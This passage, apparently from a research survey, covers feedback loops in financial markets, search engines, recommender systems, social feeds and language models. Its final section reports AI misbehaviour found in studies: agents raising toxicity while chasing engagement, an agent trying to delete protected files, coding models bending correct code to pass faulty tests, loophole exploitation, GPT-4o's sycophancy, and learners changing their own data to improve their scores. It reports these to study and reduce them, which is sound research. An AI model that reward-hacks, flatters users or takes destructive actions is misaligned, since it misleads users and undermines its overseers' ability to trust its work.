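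Filimonov and Sornette's estimates of the ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onwards. They concluded that earlier price changes had come to cause more than 70% of price changes, and linked the increase to algorithmic trading. The events they counted were changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. New or cancelled orders can move this price without a trade, and many trades leave it unchanged, so the estimates don't measure the share of trades caused by past trades, although Filimonov and Sornette later described them that way. The ratio also describes the whole market, so it doesn't give the loop gain of any one trading algorithm.

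In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud objected that the estimates depended on how quickly one assumed an event's influence fades. Filimonov and Sornette had used an exponential curve, which falls rapidly, and analysed periods of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman and colleagues used a power law, which has a long tail of weak influence, and analysed two months at a time. They found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998–2011, with no upward trend.

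They also offered an explanation for the apparent rise. They simulated markets in which the ratio stayed at exactly 1 while reactions became faster over the years, as in the real data. When they applied the exponential method to 30-minute periods, the estimated ratio was below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published results. With a power law of the kind they fitted, about 67% of an event's influence falls within 30 minutes if the fastest reactions take a second, and about 84% if they take a hundredth of a second. Faster trading can therefore raise the estimate even when total feedback stays the same.

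Filimonov and Sornette replied that the power-law method had errors of its own. The longest gaps between real price changes were more than ten times the 99th-percentile gap, compared with about three times in data simulated from a fitted Hawkes process. A few such outliers can raise the power-law estimate, and so can changes in the underlying rate of events, as in their simulation described earlier.

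This second error can be large. In a Hawkes process with branching ratio *n*, the variance of the number of events in a long period, divided by the mean, is 1/(1 − *n*)². *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, explains that the variance-to-mean ratio is 1 when events are independent and rises when they cluster. Suppose prices change once a minute on quiet days and three times a minute on busy ones, with no triggering. Over 400-minute trading days, half of them busy, the mean is 800 changes per day and the variance is 160,800. The formula gives a branching ratio of 0.93, although the true value is zero.

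Short periods omit slow feedback, while long periods include more external drift, which the method can mistake for feedback. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledged that omitting slow feedback probably made their estimates too low. Their exponential model failed statistical checks in 0.12% of 10-minute periods, 12.6% of 30-minute periods and more than half of one-hour periods. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual daily pattern of trading, but this does not remove differences between quiet and busy days.

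Comparing the ratio across events with known causes may be more informative than looking at its level alone. On April 27, 2010, prices fell sharply after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but Filimonov and Sornette's ratio stayed within its normal range. During the "flash crash" of May 6, which involved a cascade of algorithmic trading, the ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It had already become abnormal about 15 minutes before the peak, when the rate of trading still resembled that of April 27. Two events are too few to establish a reliable warning sign, and Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on this part of the work.

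## Search engines and recommender systems

Search engines and recommender systems are easier to study than financial markets, because researchers can change what appears on one person's screen and record what that person clicks. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn such experiments into a measure of a firm's influence. Performative power is the largest average change a firm could cause in its users' data by choosing among a given set of actions:

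*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) Σᵤ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*; *f*))].

*F* is the set of actions the firm could take, such as all the rankings a search engine could show, and *N* is the number of users. User *u*'s data are *z*(*u*) now and would be *z*(*u*; *f*) if the firm took action *f*. The distance between the two is dist, E is the average over random variation, and sup is the largest effect any action in *F* could have.

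To measure a platform's performative power, an investigator has to choose which users, data and actions to consider. Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring how long viewers watch a certain genre of video, or how much creators alter their videos to suit the ranking. The same platform could have a lot of power over one and little over the other. Unlike sensitivity, performative power also depends on how large a change the firm can make. A platform whose users react only slightly to each small adjustment can still have great power if it is free to make large ones.

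### Why one experiment gives a lower bound

Performative power is the effect of the strongest action in the set. An experiment on any one of these actions gives a lower bound on performative power, even if nobody knows which action is strongest.

Using averages makes the lower bound even more conservative, because opposite reactions cancel. Suppose a search engine moves its top result down one place. Of every 100 searchers, 25 who would have clicked the result no longer do, and 6 who would have ignored it now click. The click rate falls by 19 percentage points, although 31 people changed their behaviour. Performative power is therefore at least 0.31, but the bound from the experiment would be only 0.19.

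Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an existing study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the average click rate in the second slot. To extend the figure to all searches, they have to assume that the ads one person sees don't affect what other people click.

They also prove that a firm with little performative power *P* gains little by steering its users. A model trained in the ordinary way on current data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In a simplified market where users always choose the better of two firms, competition reduces each firm's power to zero.

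### The Powermeter experiment

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power over web traffic with Powermeter, a Chrome extension. Over five months from September 2023, Powermeter recorded about 57,000 clicks from the everyday searches of 85 volunteers. After cleaning, 45,625 clicks remained, nearly 99% of them on Google.

For each search, the extension hid the results page, chose one of seven arrangements at random, and displayed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement was Google's own. The others swapped two of the top three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or did both. If a participant reloaded the page or repeated the search, the extension kept the same arrangement so that they wouldn't see the original order. The researchers discarded data from each participant's first four days, when people might have behaved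 differently because they knew they were in a study.

| Change to the page | Searches compared | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Moved down one place | All on Google | 44% |
| Moved down two places | All on Google | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
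| Moved down one place, ads and shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

Moving the first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%, although the study's introduction gives 42%. The often-quoted 66% figure combines this demotion with the effect of ads and boxes. It is also based on much less data, because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of recorded events, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over several arrangements. The extension could hide these elements but not insert them, so the effect of "added" elements is the difference between the normal page and one without them.

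The volunteers were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, not a random sample, but the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place demotion in Britain. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also had to assume that the order of results in one search didn't affect behaviour in the next. This is reasonable for occasional small swaps, but a search engine that permanently demoted good results might lose its users' trust, and then position would matter less.

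The Commission's figure comes from its case against Google's parent company, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own shopping comparison service over rivals. In an illustrative calculation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that a rival gets 80% of its visits through Google, that 70% of those come while it is in the top two places, and that a small rearrangement removes about 53% of the clicks there. Google could then redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

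### Why position effects are not loop gain

Powermeter measured how a ranking affects people's clicks, but not how those clicks affect later rankings. The extension changed the page only on participants' own screens, and 85 people would be too few to shift a large search engine's ranking noticeably.

The feedback gain can depend heavily on how the ranking system turns clicks into score. Suppose a result needs 10 more points of score to rise from second place to first, and the move raises its click rate from 24% to 43%. If the system adds 0.2 points of score for each extra percentage point of clicks, the move adds 3.8 points, so the gain over that step is 3.8/10, or 0.38. If the system instead credits only clicks beyond those that first place normally brings, the move adds no points and the gain is zero. Powermeter would report the same position effect in both cases.

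Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, which shows how such a loop could sustain itself. All the tested orders were therefore close to performatively stable, and a system that sorted these results by clicks would have left each of them largely unchanged. But clicks also depended on the result itself. The result Google ranked first got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

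### From exposure to retraining

A recommender system scores the items in a large catalogue for each user and shows the few with the highest scores. The user picks one, partly from taste and partly because it is near the top. The platform records the choice, and engineers usually use these records to train the next version. The records contain no clicks on items the user never saw, even those the user would have liked.

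Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens if engineers ignore this and treat all clicks as evidence of taste. They created 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but gave less weight to items lower in the list, so an item in second place kept 57% of its appeal. This resembles the drop Powermeter later measured, although the simulation applies the discount to an item's appeal and not directly to its click rate.

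The researchers ran each recommender in two ways. In one, they trained it once, after 50 rounds, and observed another 50. In the other, they first trained it after 10 rounds and then retrained it in each of the remaining 90. They then compared the overlap in similar users' items with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except one that suggested items at random made users more alike than was good for them. Users kept growing more alike without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed their choices, and those who enjoyed their choices least had generally become most like their nearest neighbours. Comparing the two versions shows only roughly what retraining adds, because the repeatedly retrained recommenders also started with less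 data. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for recommender research, uses the same comparison to isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption about taste. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number, and a higher number makes a click more likely. Each click raises the interest by a small step, and each viewing without a click lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so with a step of 0.01 the interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per viewing.

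When the interest is close to zero, each viewing multiplies it by about 1.005, so it doubles after about 139 viewings. As with the follower-ranking platform described earlier, even weak reinforcement eventually produces unlimited growth. Jiang and colleagues call this growth degeneracy and prove that it happens under broad conditions if the platform keeps showing the item.

One simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. Users' interests drifted fastest when the recommender always chose the items that reinforced interest most quickly. They drifted slowest under random recommendations, which still didn't stop the drift. The recommender affects only the speed because the model's assumption about users guarantees that their interests will drift. The model doesn't account for boredom with a topic or for interest that fades for reasons unrelated to the platform, both of which may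 occur in real people.

Both simulations are now mainly of historical interest, and neither used data from a real platform to set the strength of its feedback loop. But they predict different outcomes if a platform switched its recommender off. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users would go back to choosing by their original tastes, while in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, they would keep the interests they had acquired.

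### Holdout groups and exposure ratios

A platform can measure the effect of its algorithm by withholding it from a random group of users, called a holdout. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a feed that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This holdout, with nearly 2 million active accounts a day, was the control group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*.

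Between April and August 2020, personalisation increased the reach of posts by Canada's Liberals by 43% and its Conservatives by 167%. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had the larger increase in six of the seven countries studied, and in Germany the difference was not significant.

These ratios depend on how one groups the accounts. For individual politicians, the study found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. If personalisation shows two politicians' posts to the same extra people, the party's combined reach rises less than if it shows them to different people.

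Ratios are also a poor measure of volume. An account that goes from 2 appearances to 6 is amplified by 200%, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500 is amplified by only 50% but gains far more views, and so more chances to be clicked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) instead subtracts an account's appearances in users' chronological timelines from those in their personalised ones. By this measure, Elon Musk's account received by far the most amplification. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which also used feeds from real users, found that Musk's posts were disproportionately visible in the algorithmic feed.

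Twitter's holdout group was not fully isolated from the algorithm, because its members still saw posts shared by users with personalised feeds. This probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed partly in response to the experiment. Both groups read posts by people who were writing mostly for users with personalised feeds, so the comparison could not show how ranking had changed what people wrote.

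A holdout measures a system's effect only relative to what the control group receives. In a Netflix experiment described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), the control group kept the existing recommender while other users received the improvements released during the test. This design can measure the effect of those improvements, but not how viewing would differ without recommendations.

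### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Outside researchers can't create a holdout on YouTube, but they can use bots to imitate users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real user had chosen. Each of the other three followed a fixed rule, choosing either the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation or a random video from the homepage.

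The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for centrist users and larger for more partisan ones. The baseline gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on the rule, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots watched more of them.

A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations follow a change in viewing. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from the history of a far-right viewer, then switched to the history of a moderate one. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bots had watched 30 or 120 before the switch. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for bots that had watched 120, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

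This second experiment measured part of the return link, from what an account watches to what YouTube recommends next. Because it used bots, which have no tastes to change, it could not measure how recommendations affect people. Powermeter measured people's reactions to a ranking, but not how the ranking changes in response. Multiplying the two results would not give a gain, since they come from different platforms and use unrelated units.

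The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out that slower viewing would produce different recommendations. The results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Three recent experiments changed real people's feeds for a week to several months. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and inserted more of them for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

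*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead used X's own settings, randomly assigning users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023. This allowed the study of people who switched in either direction.

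| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Duration | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, results pooled | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarisation down 0.03 standard deviations | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 |
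| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | No significant change |

The effects on attitudes are small, but they are evidence that ranking changes more than clicks. They were not proportional to the change in exposure. Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised exposure to them by 23% in the other, yet feelings moved by similar amounts. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first experiment, so the lack of proportionality may be due to chance. If it isn't, a single slope would describe the outward link poorly.

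For a ranking system that learns from engagement, effects on use matter more than effects on attitudes. If a change in the feed doesn't alter likes and reposts, the records of them can carry little feedback to the system. But these measurements were imprecise. People in the group that saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this roughly twofold difference was not statistically significant.

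X's algorithm also had lasting effects. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The algorithm plays no part in a chronological feed, so this difference came from the accounts people had chosen to follow. Gauthier and colleagues thus measured part of a return link, in which ranking changed whom people followed and therefore what they saw later, but they did not measure how the new follows altered the algorithm's own scores.

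People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, which may explain why switching it off had so little effect. The same explanation could apply to a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable change in political attitudes. Here, the assumption that exposure leaves lasting changes fit the evidence better than the assumption that people return to fixed tastes. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not observe.

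### User preference or the algorithm

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that claims of widespread manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Besides their experiments with bots, they cite studies that followed real users for months. Those users did not watch more radical videos over time or during long sessions, and their viewing of such videos closely matched what they read elsewhere. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar material on other sites.

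The main weakness in this argument is its definition of preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define it as the difference between what a real user watched and what a bot watched by following recommendations. But the user had already been on YouTube for some time, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes the study attributes to the user. A test that begins after those tastes exist can't detect that influence. Gauthier and colleagues make a related objection to experiments that only switch an algorithm off, and their results for people who switched it on support the objection.

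Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate the kinds of choices users are making. People looking for a shop will often accept the first suitable result, so ranking can influence their choice a lot, whereas people who want far-right commentary will probably look for it even if the sidebar suggests something milder. Powermeter offers some support for this distinction. Position mattered more in searches with more candidate results, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results in those searches were closer in relevance, though they caution that the comparison does not establish a cause.

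The evidence indicates that search engines and recommender systems strongly influence choices between similar items and have a smaller effect on political attitudes over weeks or months. It does not support the claim that YouTube's current recommendations generally push people towards extremes. Nobody has measured how much years of recommendations shape what people want.

### Turning these effects into an estimate of gain

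A platform could measure the missing half of the loop in its own systems if it also recorded how the model scores items one cycle after an experiment changes their scores.

Suppose a video platform divides its users into two groups and trains a separate copy of its recommender on each group's data, since shared training data would hide the effect. For one week, engineers add 10 points to the scores of randomly chosen videos in one group. They then remove the boost and retrain both copies. If the retrained model scores those videos 3 points higher in the boosted group than in the other, the gain for these videos is 3/10, or 0.3. Suppose engineers also keep a copy that they don't retrain, and it scores the videos 1 point higher because viewing histories have changed. Then about 2 of the 3 points came through retraining.

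*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* comes fairly close to measuring the strength of this feedback. After a temporary campaign ended, the platform continued to recommend different content to treated users. Among those with moderate initial exposure to celebrity content, the share of recommendations for such content was 1.1% to 1.7% higher in relative terms. The study attributes this to the recommender updating on users' behavior during the campaign. Calculating the feedback gain would also require knowing how far the campaign had initially moved the recommender's scores.

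Engineers may have to keep comparing scores for several cycles after removing the boost, because the new follows on X outlasted the exposure that caused them. They should also test new users or people who haven't used the algorithm before, because an experiment on long-standing users may miss changes that have already happened.

Creators, such as authors and video makers, are the hardest part of the feedback loop to include in a test. They respond to their whole audience, so a test on a small share of viewers barely affects what they produce. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to write different posts. To measure that response, a platform would have to randomise whole communities or markets that contain both the creators and most of their audiences.

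## Chat assistants and language-model agents

Unlike a recommender system, which chooses among existing items, a language model writes new text, which can affect its later outputs on three timescales. Within a session, an agent reads the results of its own actions and acts again, often seconds later. Between updates, a company turns users' ratings of the model's answers into training data for the next version. Over months or years, people may adopt the model's views and wording, then write text that later models learn from.

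### Agents that read the results of their own actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and receives the results as text. The model's parameters stay fixed during the session, so the return link runs through its context, which is the text it reads before each action. One action and its result make up a cycle.

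In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a harmful form of this loop called in-context reward hacking. They had GPT-4 repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic, although nobody had asked for that. In another test, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context reward hacking as a session in which the agent becomes more helpful by the user's stated goal, but less safe, than it was at its first action.

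Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment on four models and also gave them tasks with simulated tools. They then tried a safeguard called LCO. With LCO, the model lists safety constraints before it starts, generates several candidate outputs, and combines or rewrites them to find a safer one.

| Model | Tweet runs with rising toxicity | With LCO | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour | With LCO |
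|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 46% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 37% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 53% | 33% | 6% |

Random fluctuation alone would raise toxicity in about half of the runs, so the effect was small for GPT-3.5 and large for Llama. Part of the improvement under LCO is expected, because LCO uses toxicity scores to choose among the candidate tweets. GPT-3.5 generated the engagement figures, so the experiment shows how a model responds to a simulated audience.

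Rising toxicity also isn't enough to determine the loop gain. A request for more engagement pushes every revision in the same direction, which raises toxicity for several cycles even at a gain of 0.5. To separate the request's effect from the feedback, engineers could copy a session, make one tweet slightly more toxic in one copy, and compare the next tweets. If the change raises toxicity by 10 points and the next tweet is 4 points more toxic than its counterpart, the gain is 0.4. They would need many pairs because a model's outputs vary at random, but sessions are easy to copy.

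Later studies apply the term to different failures. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test results. The models could not alter the tests, so a model with a correct program had to keep it despite the feedback. Even models new in early 2026 often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited loopholes in their written instructions in 50–70% of cases. Asking the models to criticise their own output and then revise the instructions typically reduced this exploitation by more than 90%. The 50–70% rate is weak evidence about feedback, because a model can exploit a loophole on its first attempt.

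Engineers also need a measure of quality from outside the loop. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) has one language model edit an essay using scores and comments from another, while people separately score the drafts. If the model's scores rise and the human scores don't, the editing has raised the model's scores without improving the essay.

### User ratings as training data

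On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which reinforces responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

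OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same signal that the update had been trained to increase. Two days after the release, OpenAI concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

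The published account of this case covers only one pass from ratings to a new model, though the case is often described as a feedback loop. If users have a fixed preference for agreeable answers, their ratings push every new version towards sycophancy, however sycophantic the current one is. The loop has a gain only if the current model's sycophancy changes the ratings or the conversations in which users give them.

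*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by M. Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made users trust a model more, prefer it more and depend on it more. Users who become attached to such answers may rate them more highly, which would make the gain positive. If users instead tire of flattery, the gain would be negative.

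The strength of the feedback could also differ by topic. A 2026 analysis by Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures measure how often sycophancy occurs, not feedback gain, but they suggest that engineers should measure sensitive topics separately.

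### Models trained on their own answers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulate many rounds of retraining in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. In a self-consuming performative loop, each model trains on its predecessor's answers, and the predecessor's performance also affects who keeps asking questions. A group that the model serves badly asks fewer questions, so the next training set contains less material from that group.

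The study compares retraining with incremental fine-tuning. In retraining, developers start from the same base model each time and train it on the latest answers. In incremental fine-tuning, they continue training the previous model, so the new one inherits its parameters as well as its answers.

The researchers ran three tasks, each with an advantaged group whose share of the data grew:

- **News continuation:** The models continued left- and right-leaning news articles, with right-leaning articles as the advantaged group.
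- **Preference dissection:** The training data mixed knowledge questions with creative writing, and the test measured how far the models preferred non-creative qualities.
- **Mathematics:** The models solved easy and hard problems, with easy problems as the advantaged group.

The news and preference tasks measure preference bias, a tilt towards the advantaged group. The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning when Llama-3.1-8B continued a balanced set of articles. For comparison, other models were trained on real articles with the same changing mix.

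| Training regime | Training text | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental fine-tuning | Model's own | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Incremental fine-tuning | Real | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Retraining | Model's own | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Retraining | Real | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

By the third update, training on the model's own text had added about 12 percentage points of bias under incremental fine-tuning and 4 under retraining. Under incremental fine-tuning, bias rose by 7.4, 4.9 and 3.2 points in successive updates, each increase about 0.66 times the one before. A feedback loop with a gain of 0.66 and a constant input would produce the same pattern, with bias settling near 78%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three steps, and the input probably wasn't constant, since the mix of articles also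 changed at each update.

Overall accuracy fell, and disparate bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, narrowed as the models got worse. An engineer who monitored only the gap would mistake this deterioration for an improvement in fairness.

To reduce preference bias, Wang and colleagues used rejection sampling, generating four answers per prompt and keeping the best for training. They scored the answers for fluency and for similarity to the original human text, giving similarity three times the weight. They also drew more examples from the disadvantaged group. This method worked best of the five they tried on the news task. On the preference task, it came second to keeping all earlier data, including the original human data. The similarity score would be hard to reproduce in a deployed assistant, since a new question from a user doesn't come with a human answer.

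The study measures how training responds to changing data, but its main limitation is that it assumes how users respond to the model. In the main experiments, the disadvantaged group's share fell on a fixed schedule, whatever the model did. Wang and colleagues chose this design because researchers outside the companies can't get the relevant data from live systems.

### People who learn from the model

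*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested both links with real people. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

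Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the classifier's. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before they saw any of the classifier's answers. Over the 300 sets, their initial answers were "more sad" 56% of the time, rising to 61% in the last 50.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If labels contain no information about the faces, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It labelled every set "more sad". When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

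People who learned from other people's answers didn't enlarge the bias, and the group that saw those people's answers showed no significant change. The bias also grew less when the researchers told participants that the classifier was a person, with the share of "more sad" answers rising only to 55% in the last block.

A bias of 3.1 points in the labels became 15.3 points in the classifier and an average of 6.4 points in the people who used it. One trip round the loop therefore roughly doubled the bias, which would mean runaway amplification if the doubling continued.

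There are good reasons not to expect this in practice. Glickman and Sharot went around the loop once and did not train a second classifier on the new answers. The original human bias also shrank with practice, from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 in later ones. Finally, a multiplier of 2 requires every label in the second trip to come from people who had used the classifier. If only a tenth of them had and the rest were unbiased, the multiplier would fall to about 0.2, assuming the classifier responded in proportion.

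The outward link also varies with the task. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated the percentage by 25 percentage points. Participants' estimates shifted by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias, compared with 42% in the face task. In a longer follow-up, the shift was about 5 points. An accurate algorithm instead reduced participants' errors.

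A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long any of these effects last, which matters for a feedback loop whose cycles take months.

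### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back until a population settles permanently on a false one. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown number. The people make noisy measurements and read the language model's estimate, which it forms from theirs. They treat this estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier opinions twice.

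Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the language model's. One extra unit of confidence in the language model adds λ₂ to each person, and λ₁ of that returns from each of them. The loop gain is therefore

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the gain is at most one, the people's estimates converge to the truth. If it is above one, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 each are enough to push the gain above one.

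Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on how trust changes with group size. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are many. If the language model averaged the opinions, with λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the gain would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the language model more than they trust themselves.

In a simulation, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own beliefs. Their views converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. The agents received no new evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism can operate among language-model agents as well as in mathematical models.

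Qiu and colleagues also looked for lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between users and GPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. When they followed individual heavy users instead, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

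They describe this evidence as early-stage, since other events at about the same time could have changed the trend. More seriously, the test doesn't isolate the return link. A new version could make users' messages less diverse by answering in a different style, even if its developers hadn't trained it on anything users wrote. The downward turns are therefore better evidence that models affect users than that a full loop exists.

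### When changing users becomes the easier way to succeed

As in the biased-coin example, a learner can improve its score by making its data easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner would come to exploit auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in the data caused by the learner's own behaviour.

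Their simplest test, which they call a unit test, has a learner predict two random numbers, both zero on average. If predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. If both numbers have a variance of 1, raising the prediction from zero to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes 1 at the next.

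Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the present error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored well and were copied, so large populations often failed the test even though the goal was the same. In terms of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's identity, ordinary retraining reduces error on the present data, while selection among deployed learners also rewards changes to the data.

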